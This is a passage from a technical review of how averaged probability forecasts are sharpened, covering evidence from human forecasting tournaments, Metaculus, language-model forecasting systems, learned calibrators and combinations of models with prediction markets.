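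If forecasts fall on both sides of the base rate, she keeps the most extreme one from each side and combines the two as if they were independent evidence. For example, 80% and 40% become 73%. This method is poorly suited to correcting averaged labels. It favours correlation because that makes the observed reports more likely, regardless of where the supervisors got their information. It also gives a single overconfident supervisor great influence, and it needs the individual reports, which an averaged label doesn't preserve.

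Applying Neyman and Roughgarden's factor requires only the average and the base rate, but their proof is for forecasts of any real number, such as economic growth. Applied to probabilities, the factor can give results outside 0% to 100%. With a base rate of 50%, multiplying the average's distance from the base rate by √3 pushes any average above 79% past 100%. Neyman lists finding a reliable method for probabilities as an open problem. The proof therefore doesn't establish that √3 is the right factor for log odds. This matters for systems that average language-model forecasts and then apply a statistical correction, such as the one in *AIA Forecaster* (2025).

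When the base rate is 50%, adjusting the probability and adjusting the log odds give similar results. Neyman and Roughgarden's method, which multiplies the average's distance from the base rate by √3, turns 70% into 85%, while multiplying the log odds by √3 turns it into 81%. For rare events, the two corrections can move the forecast in opposite directions. If the base rate is 10% and the average is 20%, Neyman and Roughgarden's method raises the forecast to 27%, while multiplying the log odds lowers it to 8%.

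## What sharpening has done for human forecasts

Most of the evidence on sharpening human forecasts comes from tournaments held from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA supported five university teams, which collected forecasts of world events from large crowds and looked for the best way to combine them. It posed 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a given date. The clear winner was the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

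### The winning method

Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) describe the first year of their project in *The Good Judgment Project*. They randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to forecast alone, to forecast alone after seeing other people's forecasts, to trade in a prediction market, or to discuss their reasons in teams of 15 to 20. They then tried three adjustments to the plain average. One gave more weight to people who scored well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, another gave less weight to old forecasts, and the third sharpened the average by moving it away from one half. Sharpening helped most, and weighting by test scores helped least. The lowest errors came from the teams' forecasts after all three adjustments.

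Ungar and colleagues averaged the forecasts first and then sharpened the average. Sharpening each person's forecast before averaging worked much less well, partly because a forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log odds. They set the strength of the correction between 3 and 4, where 1 means no change, but saw no reason to think this would suit every problem. They think the correction should depend on how much some people know that others don't. Experts can predict exchange rates little better than an ordinary newspaper reader can, so there is little private knowledge to combine. When a government has rigged an election in an obscure country, somebody knows the result, but most forecasters don't and sensibly stay close to 50%.

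Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, later described sharpening as the final step of the winning method and gave the example of moving 70% to 85%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes his account and proves that one tournament scoring rule, a Brier score weighted by how often people take part, can reward forecasters for sharpening probabilities that were already accurate. Under the ordinary Brier score, by contrast, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes.

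*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a rule that averages the experts' log odds and multiplies the result by a single factor fitted to past outcomes. The rule was fitted to forecasts by more than 1,300 experts and improved on the unsharpened average. The confidence interval for the best factor includes 1.73, the value that Neyman and Roughgarden derived from theory for large panels.

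A factor near 1.73 is consistent with Ungar and colleagues' 3 to 4 because the two factors correct different averages. The mean of the probabilities needs the larger factor because it is also pulled towards 50%, an effect Baron and colleagues attribute to random error. A published factor is therefore useful only with the averaging rule it was meant for.

### How much the fitted correction adds

Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, compared several rules on two sets of questions. The first set had 462 political events from the Good Judgment Project, about a fifth of which happened, with about 500 forecasters per event. The second had 500 general-knowledge statements, half of which were true, with about 100 forecasters per statement. They fitted each correction to nine tenths of the questions and scored it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had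 scored every question. The table gives Brier scores.

| Method | Political events | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Share of forecasters above 50% | 0.080 | 0.179 |
| Mean of the log odds | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| Sharpened mean | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Mean of the five best forecasters | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| Sharpened mean with skew adjustment | 0.046 | 0.098 |

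The sharpened mean applies Platt scaling to the average. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) uses the same formula, which psychologists have long applied to individual forecasts. This scaling cut the Brier score of the plain average by more than a third on both sets. For political events the fitted slope was 3.4, which by itself turns 70% into 95%.

Such a strong correction makes the remaining mistakes larger. The sharpened mean outperformed the plain average on about 85% of the political events, but the standard deviation of its scores was 0.169, compared with 0.095 for the plain average. Someone who acts on a single forecast and can't tolerate a confident error may reasonably prefer the plain average, even though its mean score is worse.

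On the political events, the mean of the log odds did almost as well as the sharpened mean without any fitted factor. Averaging log odds corrects only for random error, so sharpening may have mostly corrected the plain average's pull towards 50% here, rather than made up for missing information. Extreme forecasts complicate the comparison, because Powell and colleagues moved forecasts of 0% to 0.05%, which has log odds of −7.6. In a crowd of 500, 50 people who are certain that an event won't happen therefore lower the mean log odds by 0.76. Powell and colleagues also didn't test a sharpened mean of the log odds, which might have done better. On the general-knowledge statements, averaging log odds achieved only a little over half the improvement that sharpening did.

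Choosing better forecasters was at least as useful as sharpening. An unsharpened average of the five forecasters with the best records scored 0.054 on the political events, better than the sharpened average of the whole crowd.

#### Listening to a confident minority

Powell and colleagues' best method also uses the shape of the crowd's disagreement. Suppose 60 people say 20% and ten say 90%. The average is 30%, but the ten may know something that the others don't. They stretch the distribution of forecasts to the right, which gives it positive *skewness*. Some skewness is normal when the average is far from 50%, so the method subtracts the amount that a standard bell-like curve for probabilities, the beta distribution, would have with the same mean and variance. It adds the cube root of this *excess skewness* to the formula:

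corrected log odds = a + b × (log odds of the average) + c × (excess skewness)^(1/3).

Past outcomes determine a, b and c. A positive c means that dissenting minorities have tended to know more than the majority, and c was positive on both sets of questions. Powell and colleagues suggest rough values of −1, 4 and 2, though they strongly prefer fitting them to each new problem. With these values, an average of 30% becomes 1% if there is no excess skewness. In the crowd with ten dissenters, the excess skewness is 1.3 and the forecast becomes 10%.

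The adjustment lowered the Brier score of the sharpened mean by about 25% on the political events and 10% on the statements. It also allowed stronger sharpening, because the formula can make the forecast less extreme when a minority disagrees. The fitted slope for the political events rose from 3.4 to 4.8. Powell and colleagues estimate that the adjustment needs at least 30 past events and 30 forecasts per event. It also needs the individual forecasts, so a developer who keeps only averaged labels can't use it.

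#### Why the reference point was not the base rate

The drop from 30% to 1% seems to conflict with the theory. Only a fifth of the political events happened, so an average of 30% is above the base rate, and a calibrated panel's average should usually move up from there. A strong push downwards could work because the crowd was not calibrated. Its forecasts were too close to 50%, so they were too high for events that were mostly unlikely.

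Forecasts for the general-knowledge statements had a clearer shared error. The average forecast was above 50% for about three quarters of the statements, although only half were true. Powell and colleagues suggest that the false statements sounded credible because their writers had made them by changing a word or two in true ones. The negative intercept corrects for this by lowering every forecast. Multiplying the log odds without the intercept would have made the crowd more confident in the false statements it already believed.

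### Noise, bias and information

If forecasters were too cautious as individuals, a gain from sharpening doesn't prove that sharpening pooled their separate knowledge. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tried to measure how much of that knowledge it pooled. They used yes-or-no questions from all four years of the tournament and phrased them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo.

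Their model divides the forecasters' errors into three parts. *Bias* is a general tendency to give change too high or too low a probability. *Noise* is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to what happens. The third part is a lack of *information*, meaning variation that does track what happens. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues fitted the model to the individual forecasts and to each combined forecast, and calculated how much of the difference in Brier score came from each part.

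Averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained people forecasting alone, 30 days before the answer was known, averaging their probabilities improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and discarding information, for a net gain of about 0.05. Averaging probits instead avoided nearly all of that loss, but did little to correct the forecasters' existing bias or to combine what they separately knew.

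Sharpening helped by reducing noise, correcting bias and combining information. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested a Bayesian rule that estimates, from the forecasts on a single question, how much of the disagreement is noise and how much is different information. It usually moves the average probit away from an assumed starting point, which they set at 50%. About half of the improvement came from reducing noise. Most of the rest came from correcting bias when the answer was still far off, and from combining information when it was near. They explain that nobody knows much about an event that is months away, but as it approaches, attentive people pick up news that others miss.

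Pooling information is only part of why sharpening works. Individual forecasts in the tournaments were too close to 50% even before they were averaged, and correcting that would help even if the forecasters had no separate information to pool. A sharpening factor taken from the tournaments would therefore be too large for supervisors who have as much separate knowledge as the forecasters but are individually overconfident.

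The split depends on the model, which assumes that forecasters don't adjust for their own noise and bias. But prediction markets provide some further evidence that sharpening leaves knowledge unused. In the tournament's second year, markets gained noticeably more from information and lower bias than the Bayesian rule did, and they improved the most overall among methods that need no past outcomes.

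Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues also tested corrections that learn from past outcomes, leaving out each question in turn. Applying a slope and an intercept to the average probit worked roughly as well as more elaborate methods that also gave more weight to recent forecasts and skilled forecasters. When they combined all of these adjustments, the slope and intercept accounted for nearly all of the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information. But for events still far off, the fitted correction sometimes added noise. Overfitting is the likely reason, because making the average more extreme also magnifies any accidental variation mistaken for knowledge.

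### Teams and superforecasters

At the end of each year, the Good Judgment Project picked the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them *superforecasters* and let them work together the following year. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar used forecasts from 44 of them to test the partial-information rule from the previous section. The forecasts covered 123 events, of which 23 happened, with an average of 24 per event. The table gives the overall scores and the two components that differ between methods.

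| Method | Brier score | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Mean of the log odds | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Mean of the probits | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Partial-information rule | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

The rule used only the forecasts on each event, without any outcomes, to estimate how much information the forecasters had and how much of it they had in common. It treated forecasts far from 50% as a sign of more information and similar forecasts as a sign of shared information. It could do this only because the model attributes all disagreement to differences in information. If some of the disagreement was error, the rule sharpened too much.

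The improvement of 0.005 over averaging log odds is also small, totaling about 0.6 in squared error over 123 events. Lowering a forecast from 20% to 10% adds 0.17 to the squared error if the event happens, so the advantage could have disappeared if a few more unlikely events had happened. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar present the test as a simple demonstration, not a thorough evaluation.

They explain that superforecaster teams often need little or no sharpening because the members know a great deal and share most of it. This also fits their finding that forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly seemed to need less sharpening than other people's. Self-rated expertise is therefore some guide to how far to sharpen, but it is weak evidence about any one person. Ungar and colleagues found that people were relatively poor at judging how much they knew compared with the rest of the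 crowd, and that weighting forecasts by self-rated expertise helped only marginally.

The decomposition study tested the effect of sharing information more directly. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues assembled crowds of ten, combining members of a single team with people who had worked alone in varying proportions. The Bayesian sharpening rule did better relative to most kinds of averaging when more of the crowd had worked alone. When nearly everyone came from the same team, it did worse than simply averaging probits. Teammates had already told each other what they knew, so their remaining disagreement was mostly noise, which the rule partly treated as separate knowledge.

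For superforecasters, the differences between the sharpening rule and the averages were small and not statistically significant. Averaging also did as well as the methods that learned from past outcomes, except shortly before the answer was known. These results make the gain in the test on 123 events look less general, even though both studies drew on the same tournament.

Later data point the other way. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions used to compare people with language models, superforecasters scored best when their log odds were multiplied by 1.72, a substantial adjustment. That factor was chosen in hindsight for a single set of questions, so it probably overstates how much a factor chosen in advance would have helped. The two findings can both be right, because "superforecaster" describes a person's past accuracy, while the correction depends on how much the members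 of a panel have in common and whether they are too cautious on these particular questions. A developer therefore can't infer the right factor from the quality of the supervisors alone.

### Metaculus and the problem of hindsight

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can forecast events and see the crowd's current estimate. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla used 899 of its yes-or-no questions to test whether a factor taken from theory could replace one fitted to the data. He multiplied the mean log odds by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, measuring them first from 50% and then from 36%, the share of these questions whose answer was yes. All the methods in the table give recent forecasts more weight.

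| Method | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Mean of the log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Sharpened from 50%, fitted factor of 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Sharpened from 50%, theoretical factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Sharpened from 36%, theoretical factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The theoretical factor, about 1.73 for a large crowd, scored practically the same as the fitted factor of 1.55, which suggests that the exact size of the factor mattered little on these questions. The proof behind the theoretical factor doesn't extend to log odds, so this result is reassuring for anyone who has no past outcomes to fit a factor to.

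Changing the reference point from 50% to 36% improved the Brier score by another 0.005, as much as sharpening from 50% had. The change matters most for averages between the two reference points. An average of 42% falls to 36% when the correction starts from 50%, but rises to 47% when it starts from 36%, as in Satopää and Ungar's rain example. The opposite correction worked for Powell and colleagues, who lowered forecasts that were already above the base rate. The difference may come from the crowds, since the base rate is the right reference point only if forecasters are reasonably well calibrated around it.

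Giving recent forecasts extra weight helped more than either sharpening or the choice of reference point. Without that weighting, the score for the mean of the log odds worsened from 0.116 to 0.130. Some of the caution in an average may come from old forecasts that people have not updated, and removing those forecasts is a better remedy than sharpening.

Sevilla notes that the 36% came from the same questions he used for the test. With 899 questions, chance would shift such a figure by only about three percentage points, so the more serious risk is that the base rate changes over time. He recommends the method only where there is good evidence that the rate is fairly stable. Neyman replies that it isn't clear what a base rate means for a mixed collection of questions, and that people should ultimately choose the sharpening factor from data. He also suspects that a fixed factor is too crude,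 because forecasts that differ less probably come from people with more information in common and should be sharpened less.

The same concern about hindsight applies to fitted factors, including the one in the logit study. Unless forecasts are already perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve their past score. The cross-validation that Powell and colleagues used prevents a question from influencing its own correction. But it mixes earlier and later questions, so it doesn't test whether a crowd's caution will last. Forecasters who learn that they have been too cautious may become bolder, and then last year's correction would make their forecasts overconfident.

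Sharpening should also help less when forecasts are public, because people who can see the crowd's estimate can include other people's knowledge in their own forecasts. This increases the overlap in what forecasters know and leaves less for sharpening to correct. Some benefit may remain, since some people will ignore the crowd and others will copy it without adding anything. The Metaculus crowd was underconfident in its early years but later improved, and the benefit became hard to detect. In a rolling test, with the sharpening factor chosen from the previous 100 questions and applied to new ones, the sharpened forecasts were only marginally better than the median and the mean of the log odds over the most recent 200 or so questions.

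## What sharpening has done for language-model forecasts

People who forecast with language models often run one model several times on the same question and average the answers. Researchers at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, have twice tested whether such forecasts become more accurate when their log odds are multiplied by √3, the factor Neyman and Roughgarden derived for large panels. The adjustment made the forecasts more accurate in 2025 but less accurate in 2026.

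### Two tests of the same factor

The system in *AIA Forecaster* runs OpenAI's o3 model ten times on each question. Each run searches the news on its own and produces a probability. On 498 ForecastBench questions from 2024, the average of the ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140, and sharpening by √3 lowered the score to 0.1076.

The gain from sharpening alone may be a little smaller. The finished system also has an eleventh agent, which looks up points on which the runs disagree and sometimes revises the average. That agent by itself lowered the score to 0.1125. The finished system's score is 0.1076, the same as the sharpened score, so the sharpened score may include the agent's effect. Without the agent, averaging the log odds of the ten runs and multiplying by √3 gave 0.1085.

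The exact size of the factor mattered little, since even the best factor in hindsight, 2.27, brought only a modest further improvement. Platt scaling scored 0.1071 when fitted to the benchmark itself, leaving out each question in turn, and 0.1104 when fitted to a different set of forecasting questions. Only a little over half of the gain remained with the different set.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied a sharpening factor of √3 to the forecasts of a system that uses GPT-5.1, which worsened its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Averaging ten runs without sharpening improved the score to 0.1417.

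| | o3 system | GPT-5.1 system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 498, from 2024 | 1,587, from 2026 |
| Weight of prediction-market questions in the score | about 15% | 50% |
| Search | Each run searches the web | Each run searches the web |
| Forecast that √3 sharpened | Average of ten runs | One run |
| Brier score before sharpening | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after sharpening | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

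Much of the disagreement could arise because the studies sharpened different kinds of forecast. An appendix to the GPT-5.1 study calls the starting forecast an ensemble mean, but the forecast's formula and score of 0.1517 are those of a single run. A single run contains random error that averaging would remove, and sharpening can magnify that error. Multiplying log odds by √3 enlarges small differences between forecasts in the range from 24% to 76%, by a factor of 1.73 at 50%, and shrinks them outside that range.

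The published scores show roughly how large the random error was. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) restates the identity that the squared error of an average equals the mean squared error of its members minus their mean squared distance from the average. For GPT-5.1, that distance term is about 0.0100, so a typical run fell 10 percentage points from the average. For o3, single runs scored 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another, which puts a typical run about 7 points from the average.

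Averaging removes this variation from the forecasts but leaves their covariance with the outcome unchanged, so the best factor rises. If single GPT-5.1 forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions (a variance of 0.0625), averaging ten runs cuts the variance to 0.0525 and makes the best straight-line factor 19% larger. Sharpening by √3 improves the score only if the best factor is above roughly 1.37, the midpoint between 1 and 1.73. If the best factor were 1.25 for one run, it would be 1.49 for the average, so sharpening by √3 would hurt the single run but help the average. Yuan and colleagues had ten runs of every question but don't report a score for their sharpened average, which would show whether sharpening improved it.

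Their experiments with shrinkage also point to random error. They grouped each question with logically related ones, such as its opposite, and moved each forecast toward the group's mean by an amount that depended on how much the runs varied. This lowered the Brier score by 0.9%, or by 1.6% when noisier forecasts moved further. Doing the same in log odds raised the score by 2.3%. Moving every forecast toward zero lowered it by 1.2%, but that takes forecasts below 50% further from 50%. These results don't show that the forecasts should have been softened toward 50%.

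Several other differences could matter, and two studies aren't enough to separate their effects. The o3 system's headline result on market questions comes from a version that saw the market price, whereas Yuan and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites. Their prompt also told GPT-5.1 that scoring would penalize overconfidence, although the o3 researchers found that changing the prompt did little to reduce caution. Neither study reports how often the answer was yes. Yuan and colleagues also don't report whether the harm from √3 was statistically significant. Many of their 1,587 questions repeat the same event with a different deadline, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

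In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that Platt scaling produced small gains for Kimi K2.5 but no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same benchmark. He measured accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Kimi gained 1.48 points when it forecast without seeing a crowd's estimate and 0.72 when it saw one. Starting from an index of 70, a 1.48-point gain lowers the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.081. Murphy also used cross-validation to choose how much to soften the average of several Gemini runs, and the chosen setting was no softening. His formula didn't allow sharpening, so the test doesn't show whether sharpening would have helped.

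### Why repeated runs are not a panel

Unlike the members of a human panel, ten runs of one model share their training and prompt, and they often find the same evidence. Each run's forecast is the model's expected forecast for that question plus random variation, so the average approaches the expected forecast as the number of runs grows. If the expected forecast is calibrated, the average of many runs needs no sharpening.

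The o3 runs disagreed too little for their separate searches to explain the benefit of √3, though some runs may have found evidence that others missed. Their mean squared distance from the average was only 0.004 to 0.006. If single forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 points, the slope formula for calibrated forecasters would give a factor of at most 1.1, even if every difference between runs came from separate knowledge. A factor of √3, or about 1.73, would require forecasts to vary implausibly little from question to question, by only 10 to 12 points.

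Most of the gain therefore probably came from correcting an error that all the runs shared. *AIA Forecaster* calls this error *hedging*, a tendency to give probabilities closer to 50% than the evidence justifies, and suggests that training on human feedback causes it. In one example, the model was asked whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. In its written reasoning, the model put the record's chance of surviving any given week above 99%. It then listed some unlikely ways the record could be broken and lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% as a hedge.

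Another example is less convincing. The model started from 62%, noted a historical rate of about 61%, and gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index did rise, but that doesn't show that 60% was too low. Hedges like the one on the swimming record hardly affect the Brier score, because a correct forecast of 97% has a squared error of only 0.0009. The largest improvements came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%.

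Hedging is also hard to distinguish from a tendency to overestimate unlikely events. Multiplying log odds by a factor greater than 1 lowers every forecast that was already below 50%, which helps with either problem if most events don't happen, as with Powell and colleagues' political events.

On some questions, separate searches do give runs different evidence. Murphy describes five Gemini runs that forecast whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one, the model found that the site uses static map images, which take people time to replace, and forecast 28%. The average of the five was 57%, and the answer was no. Sharpening the average by √3 would have raised it to 62%. Only the reasoning behind the forecasts showed which run had the important fact.

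The amount of disagreement between runs also depends on how developers build the system. When Murphy had Gemini keep a running written summary of the evidence and a current probability, the standard deviation between runs on market questions fell from 9.4 to 3.0 points, and the forecasts became more accurate. A rule that treats disagreement as evidence of separate knowledge would have sharpened the less accurate version more.

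### What different models have in common

Using different models instead of repeated runs adds some variety, but the models' errors are still closely related. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of different models correlate at 0.77 and estimates that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The standard formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), gives 1.2.

How far to sharpen depends on r, the correlation between the forecasts themselves, not on the correlation between their errors. An error is usually the forecast minus the outcome, so every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. In the coin example with separate flips, the two forecasters' reports correlate at 1/3, but their errors correlate at 2/3, and their average still needs a straight-line factor of 1.5. An error correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that models have almost no separate information.

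Questions about fixed quantities avoid the randomness of future events. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on working out unfamiliar quantities to within about an order of magnitude. Repeated runs of one model varied almost independently around its usual answer. But the average errors of 15 models correlated at 0.83, or at about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to outliers. Models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than models from different families. Averaging across models reduced their bias by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.65, compared with the 2.8 to 3.9 possible if their errors had been independent. The models may have made the same mistakes or lacked the same facts, and sharpening does not correct either problem.

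To find the best way to combine models, Aitchison and colleagues gave five models the same retrieved evidence on 113 Metaculus questions. They then scored all 101 possible combinations of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

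Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it lowered the team's score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar to the other models' forecasts. The study has no confidence intervals, and it chose the best team on the same questions it used for scoring, so the ranking is only suggestive. And *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) found that choosing the most dissimilar models didn't consistently improve forecasts.

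#### Giving agents different evidence

Developers can also deliberately give copies of a model separate knowledge. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected up to 30 documents for each of 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They gave the most relevant half of the documents to each of three copies of GPT-5.4 mini and divided the rest among the copies. Each copy made a forecast, saw the others' forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.178, which was 12% to 18% better than the strongest competing methods. When all the copies received the same documents, most of the benefit of discussion disappeared.

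This supports the idea that separate evidence makes a panel more useful, but the paper's mathematical explanation assumes that agents with entirely separate evidence have uncorrelated errors, which the coin example contradicts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a related result in which discussion helped groups of different models but not groups of copies of one model. The agents seem to need to differ in some way, whether in their training or in what they read.

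Li and colleagues' method includes some sharpening, because it gives more weight to forecasts with larger log odds. Forecasts of 60% and 90% combine to 87%, compared with 79% when their log odds have equal weight. But three forecasts of 70% combine to 70%, even if each rests on different evidence. The method relies on discussion among the agents to pool that evidence. Once the agents have read one another's reasons, they are more like the teammates in the human forecasting tournaments, whose averages needed less sharpening.

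### Learning a correction from outcomes and crowds

Multiplying every forecast by the same factor treats all questions alike. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to correct each forecast separately. Their *Beta-Bernoulli calibrator* takes a question and a larger model's forecast, and outputs a distribution over possible values of the event's probability. The mean of that distribution is the corrected forecast.

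The training loss combines the log loss of the corrected forecast against the outcome with the KL divergence between the calibrator's distribution and a histogram of human forecasts of the same event. For Metaculus questions, the histogram shows how many people gave each probability. For Polymarket, where people trade instead of stating probabilities, it shows the prices over a period of trading, including earlier prices set when traders may have known less.

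Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The table gives Brier scores.

| Source of the forecasts | No correction | Platt scaling | Calibrator trained on outcomes | Calibrator trained on outcomes and crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
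| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.138 | 0.137 |

The uncorrected forecasts were overconfident, the opposite of the o3 finding, so sharpening them would probably have made them worse. Only 17% of the test events happened, so a constant forecast of 17% would score 0.141, better than any of these models without correction. Much of the improvement in the table therefore comes from bringing forecasts closer to the base rate. With Claude's forecasts, Platt scaling beat the constant forecast by 0.012 and the full calibrator beat it by 0.016. The mean human forecast scored 0.061, far better than all of them.

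The comparison is somewhat unfair to Platt scaling. Dai and colleagues fitted it to 1,917 questions, while the calibrator was trained on four times as many and could adjust its correction to the topic. They also applied the Platt slope to the probability rather than its log odds. But the calibrator depended heavily on the larger model's forecast, and without it scored 0.140, about the same as the constant forecast.

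The calibrator also did better than Platt scaling on new kinds of questions. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, Platt scaling worsened Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251, while the calibrator improved it to 0.228. Platt scaling fits a slope and intercept, which can include the base rate of the questions used to fit them, and that rate may be wrong for other questions.

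#### Crowd forecasts as training labels

In a separate comparison, crowd forecasts and outcomes were about equally good labels for training the calibrator. With Claude's forecasts, the calibrator scored 0.127 when it learned only from outcomes and 0.125 when it learned only from crowds. With Llama's forecasts, it scored 0.138 and 0.137. These differences are within the variation between training runs. Crowd labels may have made the calibrator slightly better at ranking events by likelihood. With Claude's forecasts, it gave an event that happened a higher probability than one that didn't 74.4% of the time when it learned from crowds, compared with 72.9% when it learned from outcomes.

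These labels were unusually good, since the crowds had a Brier score of 0.085 on the training questions. To test overly cautious labels, Dai and colleagues moved every human forecast in the training data halfway to 50% and retrained the calibrator on outcomes and crowd forecasts together. With Claude's forecasts, the calibrator's Brier score rose from 0.126 to 0.157, and the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies grew from 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

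This is direct experimental evidence that a model can learn excessive caution from its labels, even when it also learns from outcomes. The calibrator's ability to rank events hardly changed, falling from 74.4% to 73.3%. Sharpening its outputs might therefore have repaired most of the damage, though Dai and colleagues didn't try it. When they sharpened the human forecasts used as labels, multiplying each one's distance from 50% by 1.5, the Brier score was 0.125, practically the same as with the original labels. They point out that most of the test events didn't happen, so pushing forecasts toward zero tends to improve the score.

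#### Training the forecaster on resolved questions

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to forecast by rewarding probabilities that match outcomes. Dai and colleagues tested two such models. Future-as-a-label-32B is Qwen3-32B trained on 5,120 resolved questions with a log-score reward. The training improved its Brier score on Dai and colleagues' test from 0.158 to 0.137. Adding Platt scaling gave 0.138, so there was no general overconfidence or caution left to correct. OpenForecaster-8B is Qwen3-8B trained with a reward that combined accuracy with the Brier score. Its score improved from 0.185 to 0.157 with training, and Platt scaling lowered it further to 0.141.

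Learning from outcomes can therefore make a separate correction unnecessary, but the result may not carry over to other questions. On Kalshi, Future-as-a-label-32B scored 0.258, worse than its starting model's 0.238, but OpenForecaster-8B scored 0.244, better than its starting model's 0.258.

Training on outcomes can also teach a model to use the reasoning behind a forecast. Yuan and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts, using its reasoning on each question and on several related ones. They rewarded accurate and logically consistent forecasts but penalized large changes. The revised forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1375, an improvement of 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the reasoning, which a correction based on the probability alone can't use.

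### Combining models with markets and crowds

A language model can improve a market's forecast even when the market is more accurate than the model. *AIA Forecaster* compared its system with market prices on 1,610 questions from actively traded prediction markets. The market price scored 0.111 and the system scored 0.126 (lower is better), but a weighted average that gave the price about two thirds of the weight scored 0.106. On the 76 market questions in ForecastBench, the system had already seen the price. It scored 0.075, the price scored 0.097, and a fitted average of the two scored 0.079, so adding the price again didn't help.

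Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, explain when a combination is worthwhile. Let g be the forecast from a market or crowd, f the model's forecast and y the outcome. The combined forecast is g + λ(f − g), and the value of λ that minimizes the Brier score is

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²].

The model is useful if the difference between its forecast and the market's helps predict the market's error. For example, if the market's forecast is 70% and the model's is 55%, a λ of 0.2 gives 67%. If the model usually differs from the market in the wrong direction, λ is negative, and a λ of −0.2 gives 73%. Unlike an ordinary average, this rule can produce a forecast outside the range of the original two.

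Tiwari and colleagues tested four open models, without web search, on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the recalibrated existing forecasts. Combining the two kinds of forecast still improved on the existing ones by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). They fitted the weights for this combination using only questions that had resolved by the time of each forecast, so the gain doesn't depend on hindsight in the fitting.

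The models contributed more where few people had traded or forecast, probably because larger crowds had already accounted for more of what the models could add. Showing a model the existing forecast before it answered made its contribution less useful. The maximum reduction in Brier score from the best combination fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072, because the model's answer now repeated part of the forecast it was supposed to improve.

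## Fitting and checking the correction

Multiplying log odds by √3 made one language-model system more accurate and another less accurate, and a developer could not have predicted which from the forecasts alone. A developer who has recorded outcomes can instead fit the correction to them with ordinary logistic regression. The difficulty is mostly in choosing cases that test the correction fairly.

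### From resolved cases to a fitted line

*From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) recommends using separate sets of cases to train the model, fit the correction (the calibration set) and measure calibration afterwards (the test set). The training cases can't also serve as the calibration set, because a model usually fits them better than it fits new cases. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) tried to save data by fitting a correction to the images their neural networks had trained on, but this did not improve calibration.

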